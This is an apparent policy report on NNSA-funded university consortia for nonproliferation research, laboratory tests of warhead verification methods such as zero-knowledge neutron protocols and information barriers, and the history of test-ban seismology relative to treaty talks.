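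The first consortium was the Berkeley-led Nuclear Science and Security Consortium (NSSC), in 2011. North Carolina State also won an award under the call for proposals that funded CVT, according to Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA awards $25 million nonproliferation grant to group that includes ORNL* (2014). Later funding rounds focused more on general nuclear science, data analysis and forensics.

| Award | Lead university and consortium | Main subject | Position in late 2026 |
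|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Berkeley: Nuclear Science and Security Consortium (NSSC) | Nuclear science and training | Funded; fourth award in December 2025 |
| 2014 | Michigan: Consortium for Verification Technology (CVT) | Verifying nuclear treaties | Ended; Michigan won a new award in 2019 |
| 2014 | North Carolina State: Consortium for Nonproliferation Enabling Capabilities (CNEC) | Sensors, simulation and data analysis for detecting foreign weapons work | Not among the current four |
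| 2019 | Michigan: Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification (MTV) | Detecting secret weapons production and nuclear explosions | Not among the current four |
| 2019 | Georgia Tech: Consortium for Enabling Technologies and Innovation (ETI) | Machine learning, advanced manufacturing and radiation detection | Funded; renewed in 2024 |
| 2023 | Florida: Consortium for Nuclear Forensics | Tracing nuclear material and debris | Funded; NNSA plans a new forensics award in 2027 |
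| 2024 | Tennessee: Enabling Capabilities in Technology Consortium (TecH) | Basic science for nonproliferation | Funded |

Michigan's second consortium, MTV, kept the word "verification" in its name and had the same director. It brought together fourteen universities and thirteen laboratories. According to Michigan's announcement, its three research areas were particle detection, secret weapons production, and explosion monitoring. Its aims included detecting breaches of current treaty obligations, according to PNNL, but disarmament verification was no longer a separate research area.

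The sample projects show the new direction. One was an underground detector that might reveal from hundreds of miles away whether a nuclear reactor is running. It would pick up antineutrinos, which are particles that reactors emit and that pass through the Earth. Another project looked for traces of secret nuclear work in plants and other living things outside a facility. Both would be most useful for monitoring a country that has not invited inspectors in. MTV's students may still have worked on warheads, but the consortium did not present this as one of its main tasks.

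Michigan's consortium, MTV, was still active in July 2023, when its students took part in the measurements that Los Alamos organised. It has apparently since ended without a successor. In June 2024 NNSA (2024) gave the next two awards to Tennessee and Georgia Tech, and Michigan is not in either group or in the Berkeley group that NNSA (2025) renewed. These three consortia match the three that the Department of Energy says it will continue under proliferation detection in 2027. The fourth, under forensics, is Florida's, which includes Michigan. The award announcements do not show whether Michigan bid again and lost.

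None of the four current consortia focuses mainly on treaty verification. Berkeley's works on low-energy nuclear physics, chemical engineering, materials science, nuclear engineering and radiation detection. Georgia Tech's applies computing and new manufacturing methods to nonproliferation. Florida's works on forensics. Tennessee's has the broadest scope and could include some verification, but NNSA's announcement does not mention any. Skills from all four could help a future inspection team, as could skills from the stewardship programme.

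Four consortia at about $5 million each cost some $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of DNN R&D's $808.8 million budget for 2026. NNSA could add a fifth, devoted to treaty verification, for about 0.6% of the budget. But one consortium is large compared with spending on warhead inspection. CVT's $5 million a year was slightly more than the average of $4.5 million that NPAC's verification projects received in 2012–2015, though CVT also had to cover safeguards and test detection.

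### Research and recruitment

NNSA has given different accounts of what the consortia are mainly for. The 2025 call describes basic research as the "primary purpose" and trained people as a "secondary benefit". But when NNSA announced the winner, it said the consortium's mission was to train the next generation of nuclear scientists and engineers while carrying out research. A decade earlier, David LaGraffe, who ran NNSA's proliferation detection office, had called developing talent a primary goal (Tabirian, 2015, *Universities, Labs Collaborate on Nonproliferation Tech, Talent Recruitment*).

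The spending and the measures of success both point towards recruitment. Pozzi said that most of MTV's money would go on student fellowships, internships and travel. *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts*, by the NSSC's leaders, Vujic and Goldblum (2021), measures their consortium's "performance" by counting people, degrees, papers, presentations and awards. Its measures of "effectiveness" all track where graduates went next, and none tracks whether a method or instrument reached a user.

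The two purposes overlap because graduate students do much of a university's research. A fellowship that pays a student to build a detector for her thesis produces a detector and may also produce a future laboratory scientist. The laboratories also have a staffing problem. Jasmina Vujic, the NSSC's director, said in *SUCCESS PIPELINE to Pair Leading Universities with National Laboratories*, the 2011 announcement of the first award, that the country needed people to replace retiring nuclear experts. Pozzi gave the same reason for MTV eight years later.

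But the purposes diverge when NNSA chooses a subject. If the aim is to recruit, almost any demanding nuclear topic will do, and a fashionable one may attract better students. In 2019 Georgia Tech deliberately looked beyond nuclear engineering and planned to draw only a quarter of its consortium's faculty from that field, according to its *$25 Million Award Will Support Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D, Education*. That is a sensible way to bring machine-learning skills into the laboratories, but it doesn't ensure that anyone works on how to inspect a warhead. A programme can therefore recruit successfully for years while a particular verification problem goes unstudied.

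### What the hiring figures can prove

The NSSC, which has published the fullest figures, supported 551 people with $50 million over its first ten years. They completed 311 degrees, including 114 doctorates. In early 2021, about 43% of its alumni were working at national laboratories or elsewhere in government, and 131 had done so at some point.

If at most 131 alumni were in such jobs, the 43% must be a share of about 305 people or fewer, not of all 551 people the consortium supported. The 551 probably include faculty and students who had not yet finished, so it is reasonable to exclude them from the percentage, but a reader who applies the 43% to the 551 will overestimate the number of hires.

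Even an exact count would not show how many people the laboratories gained because of the consortia. Students who already want to work at a weapons laboratory are more likely to apply for a fellowship that includes time at one, and some would have ended up there anyway. One associate whom CVT profiled in 2015, a doctoral student at North Carolina State, was already doing research funded by Sandia. If Sandia had later hired such a student, CVT could have counted the hire as a success despite having contributed very little to it.

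The NSSC's $50 million works out to about $380,000 for each of the 131 people who ever took a laboratory or government job. If half of them would have taken such jobs without the consortium, the cost per additional recruit doubles to about $760,000. Nobody knows the actual fraction, because the NSSC's figures have no comparison group. Both estimates overstate the cost of recruitment alone, because the money also paid for research.

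CVT's own records could have provided a rough comparison between its fellows and associates, who often worked in the same departments. Only the fellows depended on CVT for their full funding. If they had gone to the laboratories much more often than associates with similar degrees and interests, that would have been some evidence that the money made a difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, since professors presumably did not choose fellows at random. A better test would be to follow students who applied for fellowships and narrowly missed out.

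Few figures are available from employers on how many people they have hired from the consortia. *Bridging the Gap* (Staton 2024) reports that Savannah River National Laboratory had hired two postdocs and one full-time employee from them since 2012. The laboratory was not a partner in CVT, and others with longer ties have surely hired more. One of its engineers, Vincent Dinova, worked in North Carolina State's consortium as a student, which inspired him to seek a laboratory career. Cases like his make it plausible that the consortia recruit people who would otherwise go elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens.

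Setting targets in advance would help a little in judging what the consortia produced. Georgia Tech's first consortium aimed to send more than 40 graduate students and 20 undergraduates to the laboratories and to provide about 70 internships. When NNSA announced the renewal in 2024, it did not report whether the group had met those targets.

### Competing again every five years

Regular competition lets NNSA drop a weak group, bring in new universities and respond to changing needs. Its drawbacks mainly affect long projects. A doctorate can take more than five years, so a student who joins halfway through an award may need other funding to finish. CVT planned to hand its technologies to laboratories and industry in the last phase of its five years, so any delay in the research would leave less time for the handover. A new award also takes time to start. NNSA chose Tennessee in June 2024,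 but the work was not due to begin until March 2025, according to Oxford (2024), in *UT leads $25m nuclear technology consortium*.

Departments often join another consortium after theirs loses its award. Georgia Tech belonged to North Carolina State's consortium before leading its own, and Florida belonged to both of Michigan's. According to NNSA's member lists, eight of the twelve universities in CVT in 2018 belong to at least one of the four current consortia. MIT, which led CVT's work on disarmament verification, is in three.

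Expertise in verification itself has fared worse. Princeton, which led CVT's study of gaps in treaty verification and worked on confirming warheads, appears in none of the four lists. Its researchers may have found funding elsewhere, and MIT's may still study warheads under another heading. But no current consortium has a reason to keep a group of verification researchers together, and only a few universities ever worked on the problem.

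NNSA can influence what research the consortia propose through the wording of its calls for proposals. It described the 2014 award to Michigan as funding for arms-control verification technology. In its 2025 call, it asked for research in fields such as nuclear physics, radiation detection and radiochemistry, and mentioned arms control only as one of the missions in which graduates might work. A team that wanted to develop warhead inspections could have applied, but it would have had to present the work as something else.

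## Laboratory tests of ways to check warheads without revealing their design

On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos measured the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon while a Russian delegation watched. The visitors learned that the core had the agreed characteristics of weapons plutonium, but they did not see the measurements, which would have revealed classified information. Since then, university physicists have invented ways to check warheads that rely less on complicated electronics, and NNSA has paid for part of the testing. The new methods work on metal blocks and uranium plates, but most of the work needed to turn them into equipment that two rival governments would trust near real warheads has yet to be done.

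### What inspectors need to know and must not learn

Suppose a treaty requires each side to dismantle some of its warheads. The country that owns the warheads, known as the host, shows inspectors a closed container and declares that there is a warhead inside. A dishonest host could put something else in the container and keep the warhead.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two kinds of fake warhead. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but uses a less valuable material, such as reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapons-grade. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in a useless form, such as rough slabs of plutonium where a real weapon has a precisely machined shell.

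A good radiation detector could expose either fake, but its data would also reveal how a real warhead is built. The host wants to keep that design secret because a rival could use it to look for weaknesses and another country could use it to build a bomb. An inspection method therefore has to accept real warheads and reject fakes while revealing as little else as possible.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

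The national laboratories developed two approaches. In attribute measurement, the two sides agree on properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument checks whether the object has them. In template matching, the instrument compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Attribute measurement needs no reference warhead. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, called it the preferred method up to then, largely because it can avoid having classified objects at the inspection. Its weakness is that the host knows the thresholds. If an agreement asked for at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, a host could present a lump slightly heavier than that and keep the warhead. More detailed requirements would make cheating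 harder but also reveal more about the design.

A lump of plutonium would fail a template match because it would not resemble the reference warhead closely enough. But the method works only if the reference warhead is real. A common proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a deployed warhead at random, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles. Both sides would then guard the warhead, using tamper-evident seals, until it reached the inspection site, because if the host swapped it for a fake on the way, every matching fake would pass.

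Both approaches traditionally use an information barrier, which shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light. Sandia worked on a template version called the Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Kevin Seager and colleagues presented at a conference in 2001. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) cites it among the earlier template concepts. Both governments would need to trust the device, and that trust has proved harder to achieve than the measurement.

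### The demonstration of August 2000

The Los Alamos event, called the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, used the attribute approach. According to *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000), the event's planners wanted to show the Russians that an instrument could measure a classified component without revealing classified information. They also wanted to build the instrument in a way that would persuade the Russians that an inspecting country could check it.

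*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists the six attributes that the system measured:

- whether plutonium was present;
- the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, which distinguishes weapons-grade material from other kinds;
- whether the mass exceeded a threshold;
- the plutonium's age, meaning the time since someone last purified it;
- whether the sample was free of plutonium oxide, since weapons use metal;
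- whether the object was symmetrical.

The staff also measured other samples. To show that the system gave consistent answers, they invited the Russians to choose one to measure again, and the Russians chose plutonium oxide. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the staff then showed that a "security watchdog" would shut the system down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. After the staff switched everything off, the visitors could examine the equipment and question its designers.

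This is good evidence that an information barrier can work on a real weapon component, which none of the later university experiments used. It is weaker evidence that a rival would accept one, because the Americans owned the laboratory, the instrument and the plutonium, and the Russians could learn only a limited amount about the electronics by looking at them. The six results also apply to weapons plutonium in general, so they could not prove that the core had come from a warhead due for dismantlement.

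In June 2001, Los Alamos wrote the *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, which specified a simpler, four-attribute system for use at a Russian storage site for fissile material.

It is unclear which office paid for the demonstration, so it can't count as a result of DNN R&D's funding. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* traces part of the design to a joint working group of the Energy and Defense departments. Russian representatives also contributed through two sets of talks, one of them the Trilateral Initiative with the IAEA. The information barrier therefore came partly from work on particular agreements, and its designers could consult a prospective user.

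### Why both sides have to trust the same electronics

An information barrier has to satisfy two parties who don't trust each other. The host must make sure that the instrument doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors must make sure that the green light reflects a real measurement (authentication).

Each side has a reason to tamper with the instrument. Inspectors could hide a circuit that stores the raw data, and the host could add one that turns on the green light whatever is in the container. The instrument will probably stay in the host's country between inspections, which gives the host more opportunity to tamper. Joint development does not prevent this, because either side could alter the device after both have approved the design.

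The two checks also conflict. A sealed case protects the host's secrets but stops inspectors from looking inside. The designers of the early American barriers added an "open" mode so that inspectors could examine the interior when it held no classified data, but looking inside does not show what a chip does. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that such a device is likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Vavrek and his co-authors doubt that anyone will ever prove satisfactorily that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions.

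Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspecting country supply several identical instruments. The host takes all but two of them apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspectors tampered with two out of *n* instruments, the chance that the host would leave exactly those two intact is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or one in 45 for ten instruments. This helps the host more than the inspectors, who still have to stop the host from altering the two remaining instruments.

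### How a zero-knowledge inspection works

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, a method cryptographers developed in the 1980s to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an object matches the reference warhead.

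Their 2012 paper described hypothetical detectors that would start with a random number and record only part of each count. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes a version that is easier to build. Neutrons pass through the object and strike an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. The host hides this picture by starting each detector with a secret number of counts, called a preload.

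One detector is enough to show the arithmetic:

1. In private, the host measures a warhead of the declared type and finds that 4,000 neutrons reach this detector during an agreed exposure. With nothing in the way, the detector would count 5,000.
2. Still in private, the host exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds a preload averaging 1,000 counts. A detector behind a thinner part of the warhead, where 4,500 neutrons get through, would receive a preload averaging 500.
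3. The host prepares at least two sets of detectors in this way, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the object under inspection.
4. Both sides watch the exposure. A genuine warhead adds about 4,000 counts to the first detector, so the inspector reads a total of about 5,000.
5. The inspector compares the total at every detector with 5,000.

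For a genuine warhead, all the detectors record about the same total, as they would with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this result before the inspection, and so learns nothing about the design.

Totals from a genuine warhead will vary around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. The standard deviation, a measure of this scatter, is the square root of the expected count, or about 71, so roughly 95% of readings will fall within 142 of 5,000. If a fake lets through 10% more neutrons, it adds about 4,400 counts, for a total of about 5,400. That is more than five standard deviations too high, and a genuine warhead would produce such a high total by chance less than once in ten million measurements.

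The host could try to hide the fake by preparing a matching preload of 600, which would bring the total back to 5,000. The inspector's random choice in step 3 can expose this. If the 600 preload ends up with the reference warhead, the detectors will show about 4,600 for the reference warhead and about 5,400 for the fake, which gets the honest preload. With two sets of detectors, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at about 95% after five rounds.

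The method guarantees secrecy only if the host is honest. When the host presents a fake, the totals show where it differs from the real warhead, which could reveal part of the design. Glaser and his co-authors regard this risk as an extra deterrent to cheating.

### Why the preload has to be random

If the host preloaded exactly 1,000 counts every time, a genuine warhead would still give an average of 5,000, but the scatter around that average would reveal the secret.

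In this kind of counting, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average count. With a fixed preload of 1,000, only the number of neutrons coming through the warhead, which averages 4,000, varies between measurements. The totals would average 5,000 but have a variance of 4,000, so their standard deviation would be about 63 instead of the expected 71. An inspector could use that difference to work out both the preload and the average number of neutrons coming through the warhead.

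It would take a couple of hundred readings to begin to tell 63 from 71. A treaty covering hundreds of warheads of the same type could provide that many.

If the preload varies in the same way as the neutron counts, its variance equals its average of 1,000, and the variances of the preload and the neutron counts add up to 5,000. The scatter is then the same however the host divides the total between preload and warhead. The host gets this randomness automatically by exposing the detector to a neutron source for a fixed dose, but it must not then adjust the detector to reach exactly 1,000.

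### Who paid for the idea

The *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, relied on computer simulations. Its acknowledgements credit the State Department, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. Microsoft contributed in kind. The 2012 paper credits the same sources except the State Department. Neither paper names DNN R&D or a university consortium.

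Some of this money was federal, because the Princeton laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy. But the laboratory works mainly on nuclear fusion, and the main American fund for verification research does not appear to have paid for the best-known new idea in warhead inspection. The national laboratories' earlier work still contributed to that idea, which was a response to the difficulty of trusting those laboratories' information barriers.

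Sandia held a tabletop exercise on the method in September 2014, less than three months after the *Nature* paper appeared. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, presents a review of the method by Sandia specialists in radiation instruments, cryptography and arms control.

NNSA began funding this work at the experimental stage, mostly through CVT, the consortium that Michigan led from 2014. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported the first of the main experiments in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). MIT researchers ran three others, the last with PNNL.

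| Experiment | Stand-in for the warhead | Fakes | Measurement time per object | Funding credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues | Steel and aluminium cubes | The same kinds of cube, moved, added, removed or swapped | About 40 minutes, in ten exposures | CVT; MacArthur Foundation; Carnegie Corporation |
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium between plastic layers | Lead replacing all or half of the uranium | About an hour | CVT, in part; Stanton Foundation fellowship |
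| Engel and Danagoulian | Molybdenum and tungsten cylinder | Different proportions of the metals; a box instead of a cylinder | About 5 minutes per angle | CVT, in part |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Highly enriched uranium foil | Depleted uranium plate | 26 minutes to 2 hours | NNSA's NA-221, in part; MIT fellowship |

NA-221 appears from its code to be a branch of DNN R&D (NA-22). The 2026 paper does not name a consortium. In the other three cases, CVT shared the cost with private foundations or described its support as partial, so the results cannot be credited to NNSA alone.

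### Princeton's test with bubbles

The Princeton experiment used the zero-knowledge method without electronic detectors. Each detector was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid on the verge of boiling. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so those produced during an inspection add to the preload already in the tube. Compressing the gel turns the bubbles back into droplets.

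The inspector can see the final number of bubbles in each tube, because the total isn't secret. Both sides must agree in advance on how to count them. She must not be able to measure anything else about the tubes, such as the radioactivity the neutrons leave behind. The host would also cover the tubes until the exposure was over, so nobody could see the preload.

The researchers placed seven tubes behind a pattern of cubes hidden under an aluminium hood. They preloaded the tubes to match the reference pattern, aiming for a final total of 1,191 bubbles in each. The matching pattern passed comfortably. They then tried four fakes: one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube, one missing a steel cube, and one with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one.

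The method exposed the first three beyond reasonable doubt. The aluminium cube was harder to detect, because a genuine object had a 1.3% chance of producing totals at least that far off. An agreement that rejected objects only when this chance was below 1% would have accepted the fake. Philippe and his co-authors recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for changes this small.

The variance in their data also indicates how close the experiment came to revealing nothing. Ideally it would have been 1,191, the same as the expected count. It was 2,646, more than twice as high, though close to what the researchers had predicted. The extra scatter came from uncertainty in calibrating the tubes and in measuring the reference pattern, and longer measurements could reduce both. The totals did not visibly reveal the hidden pattern, but a treaty partner would want the scatter much closer to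 the ideal before inspecting hundreds of warheads this way.

The researchers tested only one angle and one neutron energy. Vavrek and colleagues raise the more basic objection that fast neutrons respond similarly to different isotopes and so might miss a carefully chosen substitute material. The Princeton group has proposed using several neutron energies to address this.

### MIT's two ways of identifying isotopes

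The MIT group developed methods that can tell isotopes apart but give up some secrecy. Its first experiment tested an idea that Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The method uses high-energy photons, or particles of light. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits photons at particular energies, which identify it.

A photon beam passes through the object and then hits a foil that the host has made from warhead materials in secret amounts. The detectors face the foil, and lead shields block their view of the object. Any uranium-238 in the object removes photons at that isotope's energies, leaving fewer to make the foil glow. The signal depends on both the object and the foil, so inspectors who don't know what is in the foil cannot easily work out what is in the object. They can still compare two objects using the same foil.

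Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian replaced uranium plates with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the change. Replacing all the uranium produced differences from the genuine object of 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations in three tests, and replacing half produced a difference of 4.6. When they measured the genuine object again the next day, it differed from its first measurement by 1.7 standard deviations, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have detected every substitution without flagging the genuine object.

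Real warheads would take longer to measure because they put more material in the beam's path and weapons isotopes give fainter signals than uranium-238. The test objects had a mass of 11 to 17 grams per square centimetre along the beam, compared with about 50 to 200 for published warhead models. The researchers' estimates imply that a compact uranium design would need about 2.5 times the exposure used in the experiment, while their worst plutonium case would need roughly 13,000 times, or about a year and a half of continuous running on the same equipment.

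The researchers propose a dedicated facility with a beam 200 times as strong and thirty detectors instead of three. It would cost around $5 million, and they estimate it could cut the worst-case measurement time to about five hours per angle. Nobody has shown this in practice, and the estimate covers only the complete replacement of the weapon material with lead. Smaller changes would take longer to detect.

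MIT's second method uses neutrons much slower than Princeton's. Each isotope of a heavy element absorbs such neutrons at its own particular energies. A neutron's arrival time shows its energy, because slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector. The host again puts a secret piece of material in the beam, here a filter, and keeps it there for both the reference object and the object under inspection.

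Engel and Danagoulian tested this at an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. They had no plutonium, so they built a cylinder of 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten to imitate the mix of isotopes in weapons-grade plutonium. Cylinders with 50:50 and 10:90 ratios of the two metals failed immediately.

A box passed when the beam hit it head-on because it had the same thickness of each metal along the beam as the cylinder. It failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees. A true copy of the cylinder passed at all three angles. An inspector would choose the angles at random so that the host couldn't build a fake to match them, and the host would change the filter for each angle to limit what inspectors could learn by combining the results.

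The experiment also left some fakes untested. Two hollow spheres of different diameters but equal wall thickness would look the same at every angle if the inspector always turned them about their centres. Engel and Danagoulian suggest also shifting the objects at random.

The researchers do not claim that the method is zero-knowledge, because inspectors can learn the combined contents of the object and the filter. The host has to make the filter thick enough that this information is useless. In one example, inspectors could conclude only that the plutonium core weighed between zero and 45 kilograms. The researchers checked this protection with computer simulations, and their experiment mainly tested whether the method could detect fakes.

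Engel and Danagoulian calculate that 6.5 centimetres of explosive around a warhead's core, the thickness in one public estimate of a Soviet design, would cut the beam of slow neutrons by a factor of about 1,000. They therefore assume that the host has already taken the core out. This makes the measurement quick, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody swapped the core while taking the warhead apart.

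### An information barrier without chips

Both MIT methods still required trust in the detectors' electronics. A digital recorder captures the full energy spectrum, and it is hard to prove that such detailed data contain nothing sensitive. Kowitt and colleagues went back to the information barrier and rebuilt it from about 500 parts large enough to inspect one by one, including resistors, capacitors and single transistors. It has no software and shows the count in binary on a row of lights.

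The circuit counts neutrons only during time windows that the two sides would agree on in a treaty. In the test, one window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse of neutrons, when neutrons that uranium-235 readily absorbs arrive. The other ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, when the arriving neutrons are ones that neither test material absorbs strongly. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The second window stops a host from imitating uranium-235 with something that blocks neutrons of every energy.

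Signals from outside the windows pass through only fifteen components before the circuit discards them, so the host can concentrate its checks on those components. A uranium foil adds a second layer of protection by disguising the counts that remain. In a real inspection, the foil's thickness would be undisclosed.

The researchers tested the device at PNNL, which had the highly enriched uranium that university campuses usually lack. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

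That figure leaves out one of the three days of testing, when the neutron source was unstable. After the researchers corrected that day's readings using a digital recorder, the readings for the two materials differed by about 3.6 standard deviations, so the device could still tell them apart, but less decisively. The comparison was also easy, because weapons-grade and depleted uranium are at opposite ends of the range of enrichment. The group has not yet tried plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape.

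Simple parts make certification and authentication easier, but both are still necessary. The researchers acknowledge that either side could substitute a doctored component, and they have not worked out how much destructive testing would be enough. Their approach does not cover the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source, which inspectors and hosts would also have to trust.

### From test objects to warheads

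Real warheads would add complications that metal blocks cannot reproduce. Two warheads of the same type are never quite identical, because manufacturing varies slightly and plutonium changes as it decays. A method sensitive enough to detect a clever fake might therefore also reject a genuine warhead. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that an age difference of less than ten years should not cause a false alarm, and their modelling suggests that dimensional differences of under a millimetre shouldn't either. How much American warheads vary is classified, so only people with access to the weapons data can check whether the differences fall within these limits.

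This limits what universities can do, however well NNSA funds them. Vavrek and his co-authors conclude that the weapons laboratories need to judge each method's usefulness and security, ideally with Russian laboratories taking part. The American laboratories could start without a treaty, perhaps at the Pantex building that NPAC is refurbishing. A test there could show whether a method works on real components and satisfies the United States as host, but not whether another government would trust the equipment.

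The research has drawn at least some foreign interest. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the MIT group's work and adds a zero-knowledge protocol based on machine learning.

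## Whether early research was ready when treaties were negotiated

When Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to police a ban on nuclear tests, they had seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion. Fourteen months later, the United States started a large research programme on detecting such explosions. By the late 1960s the programme's methods were as good as American officials had wanted in 1963, but the talks had ended and underground testing was still legal.

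Other research was ready in time. The IAEA was able to install an enrichment monitor in Iran in January 2016, six months after the nuclear deal that called for tighter inspections, because American laboratories had already spent years developing it for ordinary safeguards. In the cases below, methods that already had a user were mostly available when a treaty needed them. A method for checking plutonium from weapons, the clearest example of one that only a new agreement would use, was still unfinished when the governments lost interest.

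### Dates and funders

The table compares the dates when research began with the dates of the talks it might have helped. Some start dates are approximate because few instruments have a clear first year of funding.

| Method | First funding | Talks began | Agreement | First use | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban seismology, early talks | September 1959 | July 1958 | August 1963, excluding underground tests | 1960s, to watch foreign tests | Defense Department |
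| Test-ban seismology, later talks | September 1959 | January 1994 | September 1996, never in force | From 1995, as the global network grew | Defense Department, later also Energy |
| Measuring a test's yield on site | By about 1980 | November 1987 | June 1990 | August 1988, in a joint experiment | Energy Department |
| INF missile inspections | No separate starting date | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | Energy and Defense departments |
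| START inspections | By 1990 at the latest | June 1982 | July 1991 | 1995 | Energy and Defense departments |
| Online enrichment monitor | Forerunner by 1983; this design between 2006 and 2013 | 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | Energy Department, including NNSA |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996 | September 1996 | None | Never; prototype shown in 2009 | Apparently the US and Russian governments |

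### Test-ban seismology

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, so a monitoring network has to detect the waves and then work out what caused them. The Geneva experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, while an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations.

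*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts chose a network. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The delegations estimated that 20 to 100 events a year would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to investigate them.

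Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the technical case for a ban soon weakened. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that data from new tests in Nevada had raised the network's threshold from five kilotons to about twenty. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The true number turned out to be about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle a test by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

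In March 1959, a White House panel under Lloyd Berkner responded with a research plan that proposed about $18 million a year for better instruments and seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. Until then, national funding for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year.

The Defense Department started Project Vela on 2 September 1959 and funded it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), spending on seismology before 1970 came to $202 million, or roughly $2 billion in 2025 prices. The money paid for large detector arrays and a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, most of them outside the United States.

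Vela therefore began before the treaties, but its results were already needed by then. It still helped during the talks. American estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Better data cut the estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, the threshold the United States had proposed for a partial ban on underground tests, from about 100 a year to 40. In 1961 the United States had asked for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, but by the end of 1962 it was willing to accept eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three a year.

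The most useful discovery came too late for the 1963 test-ban negotiations. In June of that year, a group of seismologists reported that earthquakes usually produced surface waves five to ten times as large as those from explosions that otherwise looked similar. Comparing surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior became a reliable way to identify explosions. But a month after the report, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that left out underground tests.

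Earlier funding could not have prevented all these problems, since nobody had carried out a fully contained underground nuclear explosion until September 1957. But it could have provided a modern count of earthquakes, one of the figures that went badly wrong in 1959. A modest network of good seismographs might have been enough for that count.

The 1963 treaty increased the demand for monitoring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the treaty, and seismologists had more than 1,500 underground tests to measure over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that the great improvements in monitoring came from this practical work rather than from the earlier negotiations.

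Funding continued but was far from steady. ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a drop of about 86% after adjusting for inflation, and had recovered only to $18 million by 1982. In the 1990s, Congress moved some of the money to an Air Force programme for universities, but annual budget difficulties led many leading seismologists to stay out of it.

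Even so, diplomats who began work on a complete ban in January 1994 had three decades of research to draw on. ARPA was already spending most of its remaining seismic budget on a prototype of the data centre the treaty would need. The negotiators finished their text in 1996. The treaty's main seismic network has only fifty stations, but Richards and Zavales expected it to detect smaller events than experts in 1960 had expected a network of 170 stations to detect.

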